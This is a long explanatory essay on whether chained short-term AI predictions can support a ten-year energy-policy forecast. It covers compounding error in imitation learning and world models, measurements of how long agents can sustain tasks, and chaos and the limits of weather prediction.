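Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the horizon penalty can disappear even without an expert on call. They studied learners trained with a logarithmic score, which developers also use to train language models. Instead of adding up errors step by step, the proof compares the learner's entire runs with the expert's. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

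8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) and n is the number of recorded expert runs. The horizon does not appear in this formula.

The result holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates, the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task is, and the learner reuses what it learns across steps. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R grows with the horizon and so does the shortfall, though only linearly. If the learner also needs a separate rule for each step, a longer task means more rules to learn, and the shortfall grows quadratically again. When the expert acts partly at random and every step can earn a reward, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy can also grow with the square of the horizon.

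Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the total reward normalised. With the number of expert runs held fixed, the robot's shortfall did not depend on the horizon, and the game player's shrank slightly as the horizon grew. So a longer chain does not necessarily lead to worse results, which supports the minister's argument. But n counts complete runs, each as long as the task. Developers can record hundreds of walks by a simulated robot, whereas the ministry has records of only a few decades, during which the electricity system kept changing.

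The guarantee also requires the learner to match the expert in a strict sense, which is feasible when actions are discrete, like words or button presses. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that this is generally unattainable for continuous actions such as steering angles. They constructed systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, yet any learner with a smooth, deterministic policy makes errors that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The expert's data fit two different systems, and a policy that copies the expert well enough will destabilise one of them. In a simulation, sending no control signal caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and it eventually did better than every learned policy.

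The value of L for an environment alone may therefore be misleading once someone acts on the forecasts. An electricity market that recovers from shocks by itself might not recover if a ministry adjusted it every month using an imperfect model. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that compounding stays limited if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. In their simulations, it lessened when the learner carried out actions in groups of four or eight.

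### How long rollouts have become

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), Lambert, Pister and Calandra measured how errors grow in neural networks trained on one-step predictions. They simulated simple three-variable systems, setting a parameter ρ so that disturbances either died out (ρ below 1) or grew (ρ above 1). They trained each model on 100 trajectories and tested it on others. For clearly stable systems, the error levelled off after a short horizon. The error worsened quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot.

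Other factors mattered less. More random noise made predictions worse overall but did not make errors grow faster along the chain. When Lambert and colleagues kept the dynamics comparable, raising the number of variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on error growth. The models' accuracy ranking also changed from one simulated robot to another.

An error that levels off can still be large. Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases predictions were already useless for control by the time the error leveled off. In the simple systems, always predicting zero was about as accurate as using the neural network. A rollout that does no better than that constant prediction has no skill, even if its error has stopped growing.

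For years, a common response was to keep rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots partly on experience generated by a learned model. Each rollout started from a real state in the robot's past and ran for only a few steps, so the model never had to predict a whole 1,000-step episode. For a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained the robot less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. With short rollouts, a four-legged robot needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance of a leading method without a world model after 3 million.

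Much longer rollouts now work in some settings. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents only on fixed datasets. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, their longest rollouts ran 256 to 1,000 steps. They trained 100 models on the same data and ended a rollout when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the real data. They also rescaled the network's internal signals at each step, which limits how far a single prediction can move the state. In one test without this rescaling, the predicted states began to diverge after about 10 steps.

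The method needed long rollouts. When Ni and colleagues cut rollouts short by ending them at a much lower level of disagreement, the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. An agent has to estimate the value of everything that would happen after a rollout ends, and these estimates tend to be too high. Longer rollouts make the agent depend on them less. The best competing method scored 83.6 on the same datasets. In maze tasks, where the data covered fewer situations, the new method scored 28.8, while the best competing method with a world model scored 64.9.

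An agent in training can abandon a rollout when its models' predictions diverge and practise on another. The ministry needs a forecast for year ten even if the predictions start to diverge in year three, though it could use the divergence to judge how far to trust that forecast.

### Video and robots

Video world models now run for about a minute. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) compared twelve models on robot manipulation. They used different autoencoders, which compress video frames into the compact form in which the models make predictions. Each model ran for 64 seconds (1,280 frames) on 256 clips, and none collapsed. But the model with the Wan 2.2 autoencoder started best and drifted fastest. Its Fréchet video distance, a measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones, rose by 14.5 points a second, compared with 0.8 to 2.7 for the others.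 By about 9 seconds, its frames were further from the real ones than those of every model in a family called CADRE.

Premise 2 fails here because the model that was best at the start was not best over the whole chain. The premise held in *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which scored robot videos second by second. The model of the same name had the best image fidelity throughout 40 seconds. Sometimes no model has an early lead. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared three world models whose image quality was similar early in a 100-step rollout. By the end, one model's images were severely corrupted in all three test trajectories.

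The errors in a rollout may also share a direction. Like a forecaster's consistent bias, such errors do not cancel out. *LongForcing* (2026) found that the internal features of a video model shifted in a common direction during rollouts across 20 videos.

Image quality is only part of accuracy, since a sharp, realistic video can show a robot lifting a cup that it actually dropped. The *WorldOracle* (2026) benchmark tests for this by giving a model the first observation and the sequence of actions from a real robot's run, then comparing the predicted events with the real ones, including in runs where the robot failed. The seven models tested had different strengths and weaknesses.

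The ministry only needs to tell which programme will turn out better, not what every month will look like. World models have done well on a similar task, predicting how well different robot policies will perform. Researchers run each policy inside the world model and compare the results with real trials. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between the two. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), where rollouts lasted up to 40 seconds, the correlation was 0.87 after the researchers fine-tuned the model. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that policies did better in its world models than in reality because the models made tasks too easy. A model with that fault can still rank policies correctly if it inflates all their results by about the same amount.

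Some errors in a predicted state also have little effect on the decision. In *Token-World* (2026), the predicted features had an average similarity of 0.77 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The actions a robot policy chose from the predicted features had a similarity of 0.94 to the actions it chose from the real ones.

These results depended on real trials, which let the researchers check a world model's rankings. The ministry will build only one of its two programmes, and only after ten years will it learn how that one turned out. Asking the AI to search for the best of many possible programmes would add another risk. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the more an agent plans inside a flawed model, the more it may exploit the model's errors. The programme that looks best may be the one the model predicts least accurately. Janner and colleagues found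 no sign of this in their hopping robot, but they used short rollouts.

### Can better methods rescue the chain?

A defender of the minister's argument can reply that compounding error is an engineering problem and that engineers keep finding ways to reduce it.

One approach is to train for the distant outcome. Developers can penalise a model for its error many steps ahead instead of one, or have it predict the distant state without feeding intermediate predictions back in. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the second option in world models that describe states in text. It compared a model that reused its own predictions with one that reasoned its way to the distant state without reusing them, keeping the underlying language model, data and training recipe the same. The model that reused its predictions was less accurate at long horizons, and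 the gap persisted as training improved. A false fact inserted into the state persisted through that model's rollout, but its effect faded in the other model.

This remedy needs no new observations after the forecast, so it can help with a forecast made today about year ten. But it needs past examples of outcomes at the same horizon, or at least at other long horizons. Such examples are scarce, and the same scarcity made direct forecasts of economic series less accurate than chained ones.

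Developers can also train a model on its own outputs. In Self Forcing, a video model generates a stretch of video during training and learns from the result, so it practices continuing from its own flawed frames. Jeon and Ye combine real context with context that the model predicted one step earlier. *AlayaWorld* (2026) notes that such methods address error accumulation directly but usually need extra training on long rollouts, simulated errors or model-specific techniques.

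Correcting for drift can reduce it substantially. *Clean Forcing* (2026) compared a video model with a corrected version on 128 prompts. Both started with similar image quality, but the original's declined throughout the 50-second videos, while the corrected version's held steady after 10 seconds. The same approach reduced drift by 48% in an interactive world model and by 60% in a driving model, though the driving model's videos then contained 17% less motion.

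The improvement may not extend far beyond the lengths used in training. *LongForcing* notes that Self Forcing refines a model only within a short rollout window, and *ABot-World-0* (2026) says that long-range drift persists even in models trained on their own rollouts. The developers of a ten-year forecaster could generate 120-month rollouts for training, but they would have few real decades to compare them with.

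Some methods correct a rollout while it is running. *Cycle-World* (2026) trains a second model to predict backwards in time and uses it to correct 60-second videos as the first model generates them. Neither this method nor training a model on its own outputs requires new observations, so both could in principle help with a forecast made today. However, a corrector that only checks whether a sequence is coherent cannot determine which of several coherent futures will happen. It could remove a contradiction between predicted prices and demand in the ministry's forecast, but it could not predict whether a war would interrupt gas supplies in year six.

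Another remedy is to take fewer, longer steps. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes hierarchical models, which make high-level predictions over long periods so that they need fewer steps. Lambert and colleagues found that a model of a small flying robot was clearly more accurate over a given period when they trained it on data with longer intervals between measurements.

The ministry could replace 120 monthly steps with ten yearly ones, so that new errors enter only ten times. The market itself would be no more stable, because differences that grow by a factor of 1.1 a month grow by a factor of 1.1¹², or about 3.1, a year. By the bound above, the yearly chain does better if its one-year error is smaller than the error twelve monthly steps could build up, which is 12e for L = 1 and about 21e for L = 1.1. The yearly chain needs no new observations, but a yearly model, like a direct forecast,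 has far fewer past examples to learn from.

Robots usually avoid long rollouts by replanning from new observations. Many plan some 20 to 30 steps ahead, carry out the beginning of the plan, then observe the result and plan again. Each accurate observation resets the accumulated prediction error to zero. But observing more often is not always better. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that a policy trained on only 100 demonstrations did best when it carried out four actions between observations, and attributed this largely to compounding errors. With more data, other features of the demonstrations mattered more.

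The ministry cannot use fresh observations to improve today's forecast of year ten, because those observations do not exist yet. The short rollouts of Janner and colleagues have the same limitation, since the latest real state the ministry can start from is today's. A rollout of 15 monthly steps would therefore end after a year and a quarter.

Restarting a forecast from actual conditions can help only with decisions that a ministry can postpone. If the ministry orders wind farms in batches, it can restart its forecast from the current market before each order, but it still has to predict how each batch will perform over its working life.

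## Long tasks carried out by AI agents

Agents provide the closest test of chaining in current AI. They are language models that work on a task by taking many actions in a row, such as editing a file, running a program and reading the result. Developers can find out within days whether an agent that does well on ten-minute tasks also does well on ten-hour ones.

### Getting every step right

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of completing n steps is then pⁿ.

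| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

In this model premise 2 always holds, since a higher p means a higher pⁿ for every n. Small differences in accuracy per step also become large differences in task length. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can handle tasks ten times as long as one that gets 99% right, though a test of single steps would show a gap of less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the length at which success falls to s as ln(s)/ln(p). To double that length, developers have to remove about half of the remaining errors, so the length can keep doubling while the gains per step become too small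 to notice.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same reasoning against autoregressive language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using everything written so far as input for the next. If every token has some fixed chance of making the answer permanently wrong, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that the design was unsuited to long answers.

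That conclusion holds only if errors are independent and permanent, and they may be neither. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any damage. Then only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Programming agents routinely repair errors by reading the error message when a test fails and trying again.

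### Models that see their own mistakes

Errors that depend on one another can also make long tasks less reliable. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had kept fewer than half of its runs free of errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would not have happened until turn 69.

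The models' success rate per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the text alone lowered accuracy somewhat. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. One possible reason is that training rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Larger models kept the total correct for longer, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. World models have a similar weakness when their own errors become their inputs.

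Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, and they could carry out many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100, which would require about 99.97% accuracy per step if accuracy stayed constant. Reasoning models still write one token at a time, which is the design LeCun criticised, so that design was not what had held the earlier models back.

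The experiment gives the minister mixed support. Better models lasted longer, but their first-step scores hardly differed, so a one-step test would have been nearly useless for ranking them.

### METR's measure of task length

Real tasks do not divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times most tasks by paying professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent on each task six times, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR calls this length the agent's 50% time horizon. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do and is unrelated to a forecast's horizon. It also differs from the time the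 agent spends working, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

In early 2025, the best model's figure was 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's newest results in November, using a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

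The trend in time horizons is more certain than the estimate for any one model. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to test it. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest, and most of the human times in the new set are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the earlier results with different assumptions about the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change every model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10% in any of the recalculations.

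The human times also come from people without much background on the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would need longer than someone already working on the project. Most of the tasks also have an answer that a computer can check. The November update added a few that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below.

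### Does an agent's failure rate change during a task?

METR's data let us test whether pⁿ describes real agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time the task would take a human. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

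The model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon will be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was about 0.25 (15 minutes compared with 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model also predicts that an agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

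People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly than the agents' as tasks got longer. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The higher figure might also come from mixing people of different ability, since the weaker ones drop out early and the stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

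Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that by February 2026 Ord had changed position and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. This would favor chaining, because an agent that got through the first day would be less likely to fail on the second. But Zhao proves that METR's curves can't establish such a decline. Suppose that an agent never fails at half of all tasks and fails at 2% of steps in the other half. Its average failure rate on the first step is 1%. After 100 steps, it has completed all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall, compared with 37% if the failure rate were 1% on every task. Among the attempts still going, the failure rate has dropped to about 0.2%, although it never changed within any task. GPT-5's results show similar variation between tasks. On tasks of roughly two hours, it always succeeded at about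 a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao avoids the problem by using repeated attempts at the same task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, then succeeding twice at the same one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. For the median leading model, it was only about as likely as succeeding once at a task of 1.3 to 1.4 hours. The second hour of a task therefore appears to be harder than a repeat of the first, as it would be if errors compounded.

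This result rests on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and it disappeared for all ten leading models in METR's newer dataset when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Longer tasks may also be harder per hour for an AI than for a person. To find out, researchers would have to run agents on the same task cut off at several lengths. So far, there is no good evidence that getting through the early part of a task makes failure less likely in the later part.

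### From a week to a year

If an agent completes half of all week-long tasks and its failure rate stays constant, its chance of completing a 50-week project is 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. To have an even chance, it would need a 98.6% chance of success each week.

Many people nevertheless find it intuitive that an agent able to do a week of real work could do a year of it with little extra ability. The agent could write down what it has done at the end of each week, and a fresh copy could continue from the notes. Human organisations finish projects that outlast any employee's time there, and employers hire people for years after a trial of a few days. If a reviewer also checks the work every week and sends back bad work, a failed week delays the project instead of ruining it. An agent with a 50% success rate would then need two attempts at each week's work on average, so a 50-week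 project would take about 100 weeks of agent work. That is slow but feasible, and the copies could make up the time if they worked faster than people.

This argument works for tasks that a capable newcomer could take over at any point after a short conversation and a look at the files. Sceptics reply that much important work is different. Suppose an official at the energy ministry spends a year negotiating with the nuclear regulator. By the autumn, the official knows which objections are bargaining positions, which engineer's doubts the regulator takes seriously, and why a compromise that looks obvious failed in March. Little of this is in the files, partly because nobody knew in March what would matter in the autumn. If a new negotiator took over every Monday, they would keep reopening settled questions. Dividing such a project into weekly pieces is also difficult, and may require the same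 understanding that the division was supposed to make unnecessary.

METR's definition of a task reflects part of this objection. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

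The two sides disagree mainly about how much of this understanding can be put into writing. An agent can reread a whole project's code and correspondence in minutes, which no new employee can do. This may not help if the important facts were never recorded, or if they are too numerous and interdependent for the agent to use all at once. The sceptics add that hiring after a trial works for people because those who do well for a week usually do well for years. But AI models can already pass many work trials for jobs they could not do.

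Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily with each multiplication of length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some forecasters expect each further multiplication to become easier, so that going from one week to ten takes less new skill than going from one hour to ten, but the available data don't show this. There were too few very long tasks to say what happens beyond a week.

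Results from real workplaces fit the sceptics' view better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform on work that the company's researchers delegate to them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents complete 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. The best models reach a similar rate on METR's tasks that take a person about a week. The results also vary greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

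At an 80% success rate, the gap may be wider still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times those agents can handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times those they can handle inside Google. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a different index of AI ability, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a shortfall when the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, with none meeting the standard it expects of employees.

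These shortfalls could arise because agents lack background knowledge, since colleagues who assign work leave much unsaid. They could also arise because it is hard to train models on work that no computer can grade. If the second explanation is right, agents might still be able to do longer tasks by chaining weeks of work together, once they can do a real week of work.

### Feedback during a task

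An agent gets feedback throughout a long task. If it misunderstands a file format in the first hour, a program may crash in the third, and the agent can then fix the mistake. It can also plan its next step from each new result, as a robot replans from new observations. The weekly reviewer provides the same opportunities in a year-long project. In both cases, an error can be repaired only if someone or something can detect it before the task ends.

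A ten-year forecast made today gets no such correction. If its prediction for month 14 is wrong, the events that would reveal the mistake have not happened yet, so the remaining 106 months of the forecast build on that mistake.

Managing a power system for ten years involves both correcting problems as they appear and making decisions long before their results are known. An agent overseeing the construction of wind farms would find out within weeks that a cable supplier was late and could change the schedule, so a good record on long tasks would be a reason to trust it with that job. But the agent would have to choose between wind and nuclear before construction began, from a forecast alone.

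## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Premise 3 is that something about year ten is predictable today. If that is false, a forecast that is never corrected can't help the ministry choose. The main reason to doubt the premise is chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two starting states grows until the states are no more alike than two picked at random. Meteorologists have estimated how far ahead this lets anyone forecast the weather. Nobody has a comparable estimate for economies or governments, and people disagree about how closely they resemble the weather.

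### How small errors grow

The logistic map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. It is a deterministic rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then about 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022.

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting value as 0.300001 when it is really 0.3. The error is one millionth at first, 1.6 millionths after one step and 4.4 millionths after two. It shrinks to 1.3 millionths at the third step but reaches 65 millionths by the sixth. Each step multiplies a small error by 4 − 8x (ignoring the sign), which is close to 4 when x is near 0 or 1 and close to zero when x is near 0.5. Over many steps, a small error doubles once per step on average, which would multiply it by 64 in six steps.

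A change of variable explains the doubling. Let x = sin²(πθ), where θ is between 0 and 1. Since 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ), each step of the map doubles θ. (If the result is above 1, the forecaster can subtract 1 without changing x.) Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, so each step uses up one binary digit of what the forecaster knows about θ. A measurement accurate to one in a million provides about 20 binary digits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. After 20 steps no known digits remain, and x could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. A measurement a thousand times finer provides 10 more digits, enough for only 10 more steps.

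The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which a very small error grows. After n steps, the error is roughly the initial error times e^(λn), so the longest horizon at which a forecast stays within a given tolerance is

horizon = ln(tolerance ÷ initial error) ÷ λ.

For the logistic map, the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. With an initial error of one in a million and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is 11.5 ÷ 0.69, or about 17 steps. The bound on rollouts in learned world models used L, the largest factor by which one step can multiply an error. L is 4 for this map. The Lyapunov exponent gives a more realistic horizon because it describes typical error growth.

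Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only a little. To forecast 40 steps ahead instead of 20, the forecaster would have to measure the starting value to one part in a trillion. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that this would constrain even an AI with unlimited computing power. Computation can't recover digits that nobody measured, and thermal noise and quantum effects limit how finely anyone can measure.

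### How a better forecaster's lead changes

Suppose an analyst can narrow θ down to a range about a thousandth wide (2⁻¹⁰), and an AI can narrow it down to about a millionth (2⁻²⁰). Both know the rule, and both forecast the average of all the values of x that are still possible. The baseline is to forecast 0.5 every time, which is the map's long-run average. If the range of possible θ has width w, then skill, averaged over starting points, is

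[sin(πw) ÷ (πw)]²,

and w doubles at each step until it reaches 1, where skill is zero.

| Steps ahead | Analyst's skill | AI's skill | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 20 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

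Comparing one-step forecasts would show almost no difference between the AI and the analyst. Between 10 and 15 steps, the AI is nearly perfect and the analyst does no better than the baseline. From step 20 on, the two tie. The minister's one-month record doesn't show where ten years would fall on such a curve.

Once the AI loses its advantage, it matches the baseline only if it recognises that its information no longer improves its forecasts. If it kept applying the rule to its best guess of the starting value, its forecasts after step 20 would vary as widely as the true values but have no relation to them, and its mean squared error would be 0.25, twice the baseline's 0.125.

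### Why the weather may have a fixed limit

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described chaos in a system of three equations. As in the logistic map, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by about the same amount of time, so in principle a forecaster can predict as far ahead as desired by measuring precisely enough. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict because it contains motions of many sizes, from gusts of wind to storms thousands of kilometres across. Errors in the small motions grow fastest and spread to larger ones.

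Lorenz found that whether weather prediction has a fixed limit depends on how much energy the small motions contain, according to *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Let E(k) be the energy at wavenumber k, which is higher for smaller motions. If E(k) falls more slowly than k⁻³ as k increases, errors double faster at smaller scales, and this can impose a fixed limit. If E(k) falls more steeply, there may be no limit.

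A rough calculation shows why k⁻³ is the dividing line. A motion of wavenumber k takes a time of about 1/√(k³E(k)) to change substantially. If E(k) is proportional to k⁻³, this time is the same at every scale. An error that starts at a scale half as large then needs one more stage of the same length to reach the largest storms, and halving the scale again and again can buy any amount of time. But if E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), each halving of the scale cuts the time to 63% of what it was. Suppose the last stage, in which errors reach the largest storms, takes 5 days. Then an error that starts at an infinitely small scale needs

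5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.3 + 0.8 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The first five terms add up to about 12.2 days, so all finer measurements together could add only 1.3 days. The 5-day figure is invented, and in the real atmosphere only motions smaller than about 400 kilometres follow the k^(−5/3) pattern. But the calculation shows how a forecast horizon can stay finite no matter how finely anyone measures. Meteorologists often reserve "butterfly effect" for this fixed limit and don't use it for ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

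### Estimates of the weather limit

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much longer weather forecasts would last if the atmosphere could be measured almost perfectly. They used the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a grid spacing of 9 kilometres, and ran ten forecasts from slightly different starting states for each of six dates. When the starting states differed by as much as present-day measurement uncertainty, the forecasts diverged for 10 to 12 days, until they were as different from each other as random weather for the season. When the initial differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days.

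Cutting the error in the starting state tenfold would therefore extend the forecast range by 3 to 5 days, and halving it would add about two days. At the time of the study, forecasts had skill out to about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of the error with the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum, α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and β is the rate at which small-scale processes such as thunderstorms add new error. If β were zero, a smaller initial error would always buy more time. With β above zero, the error grows even from a perfect start. When they set the initial error in the fitted equation to one part in ten billion, the error curve was almost the same as after the tenfold improvement. If the equation holds, any further improvement would extend forecasts by only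 hours or minutes.

The limit is shorter for smaller features. Zhang and colleagues put it below 3 days for features smaller than 200 kilometres, below 5 days for those smaller than 400, and below 10 days for those smaller than 1,000.

These estimates depend on the quality of the models used to make them. Zhang and colleagues found similar error growth in a second model with a 3-kilometre grid, but they could run only one pair of ten-day forecasts with it. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method, partly because real models contain errors. Sun et al. (2020) answered in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* that this concern does not apply to an intrinsic limit, which is the limit for a forecaster with a nearly perfect model. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models could change the estimate, though they expect finer models to show faster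 error growth, at least at small scales.

The two-week figure is also a limit on state prediction, specifically on single forecasts of a particular day's weather. Forecasts that average many model runs can keep some skill for longer, and long-run statistics can remain predictable for longer still. For day-to-day weather, a forecaster with a tenth of today's initial error would have the greatest advantage in the second week and almost none by the end of the third.

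### AI weather models without the butterfly effect

AI weather models now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures of accuracy. They make longer forecasts by repeatedly applying a learned prediction of the next few hours, so they are a good test of whether success at short-term prediction brings an understanding of the long term.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran the AI model Pangu-Weather from starting states that differed by tiny amounts. These differences did not grow very fast at first, as they do in a physics-based model, so an experiment with Pangu-Weather alone would wrongly suggest that ever finer measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. When the initial differences were as large as today's measurement errors, the model behaved much like a physics-based one.

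Other AI models had the same problem as Pangu-Weather. In a follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six AI models with different designs. In the most detailed physics-based simulation, a measure of the difference between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. No AI model reproduced this pattern consistently. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise. The noise disappeared from two models when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

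The follow-up also gives another estimate of the limit. Selz and Craig reduced the initial uncertainty in a physics-based model to a thousandth of today's level, a hundred times further than Zhang and colleagues had gone. The gains shrank once the uncertainty was below about a tenth of today's, and the forecast horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. A different definition of a useful forecast would make the horizon somewhat longer or shorter.

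Some newer AI models generate many possible forecasts to represent uncertainty. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four such models and found that uncertainty grew realistically at large scales, but that the models still did poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales.

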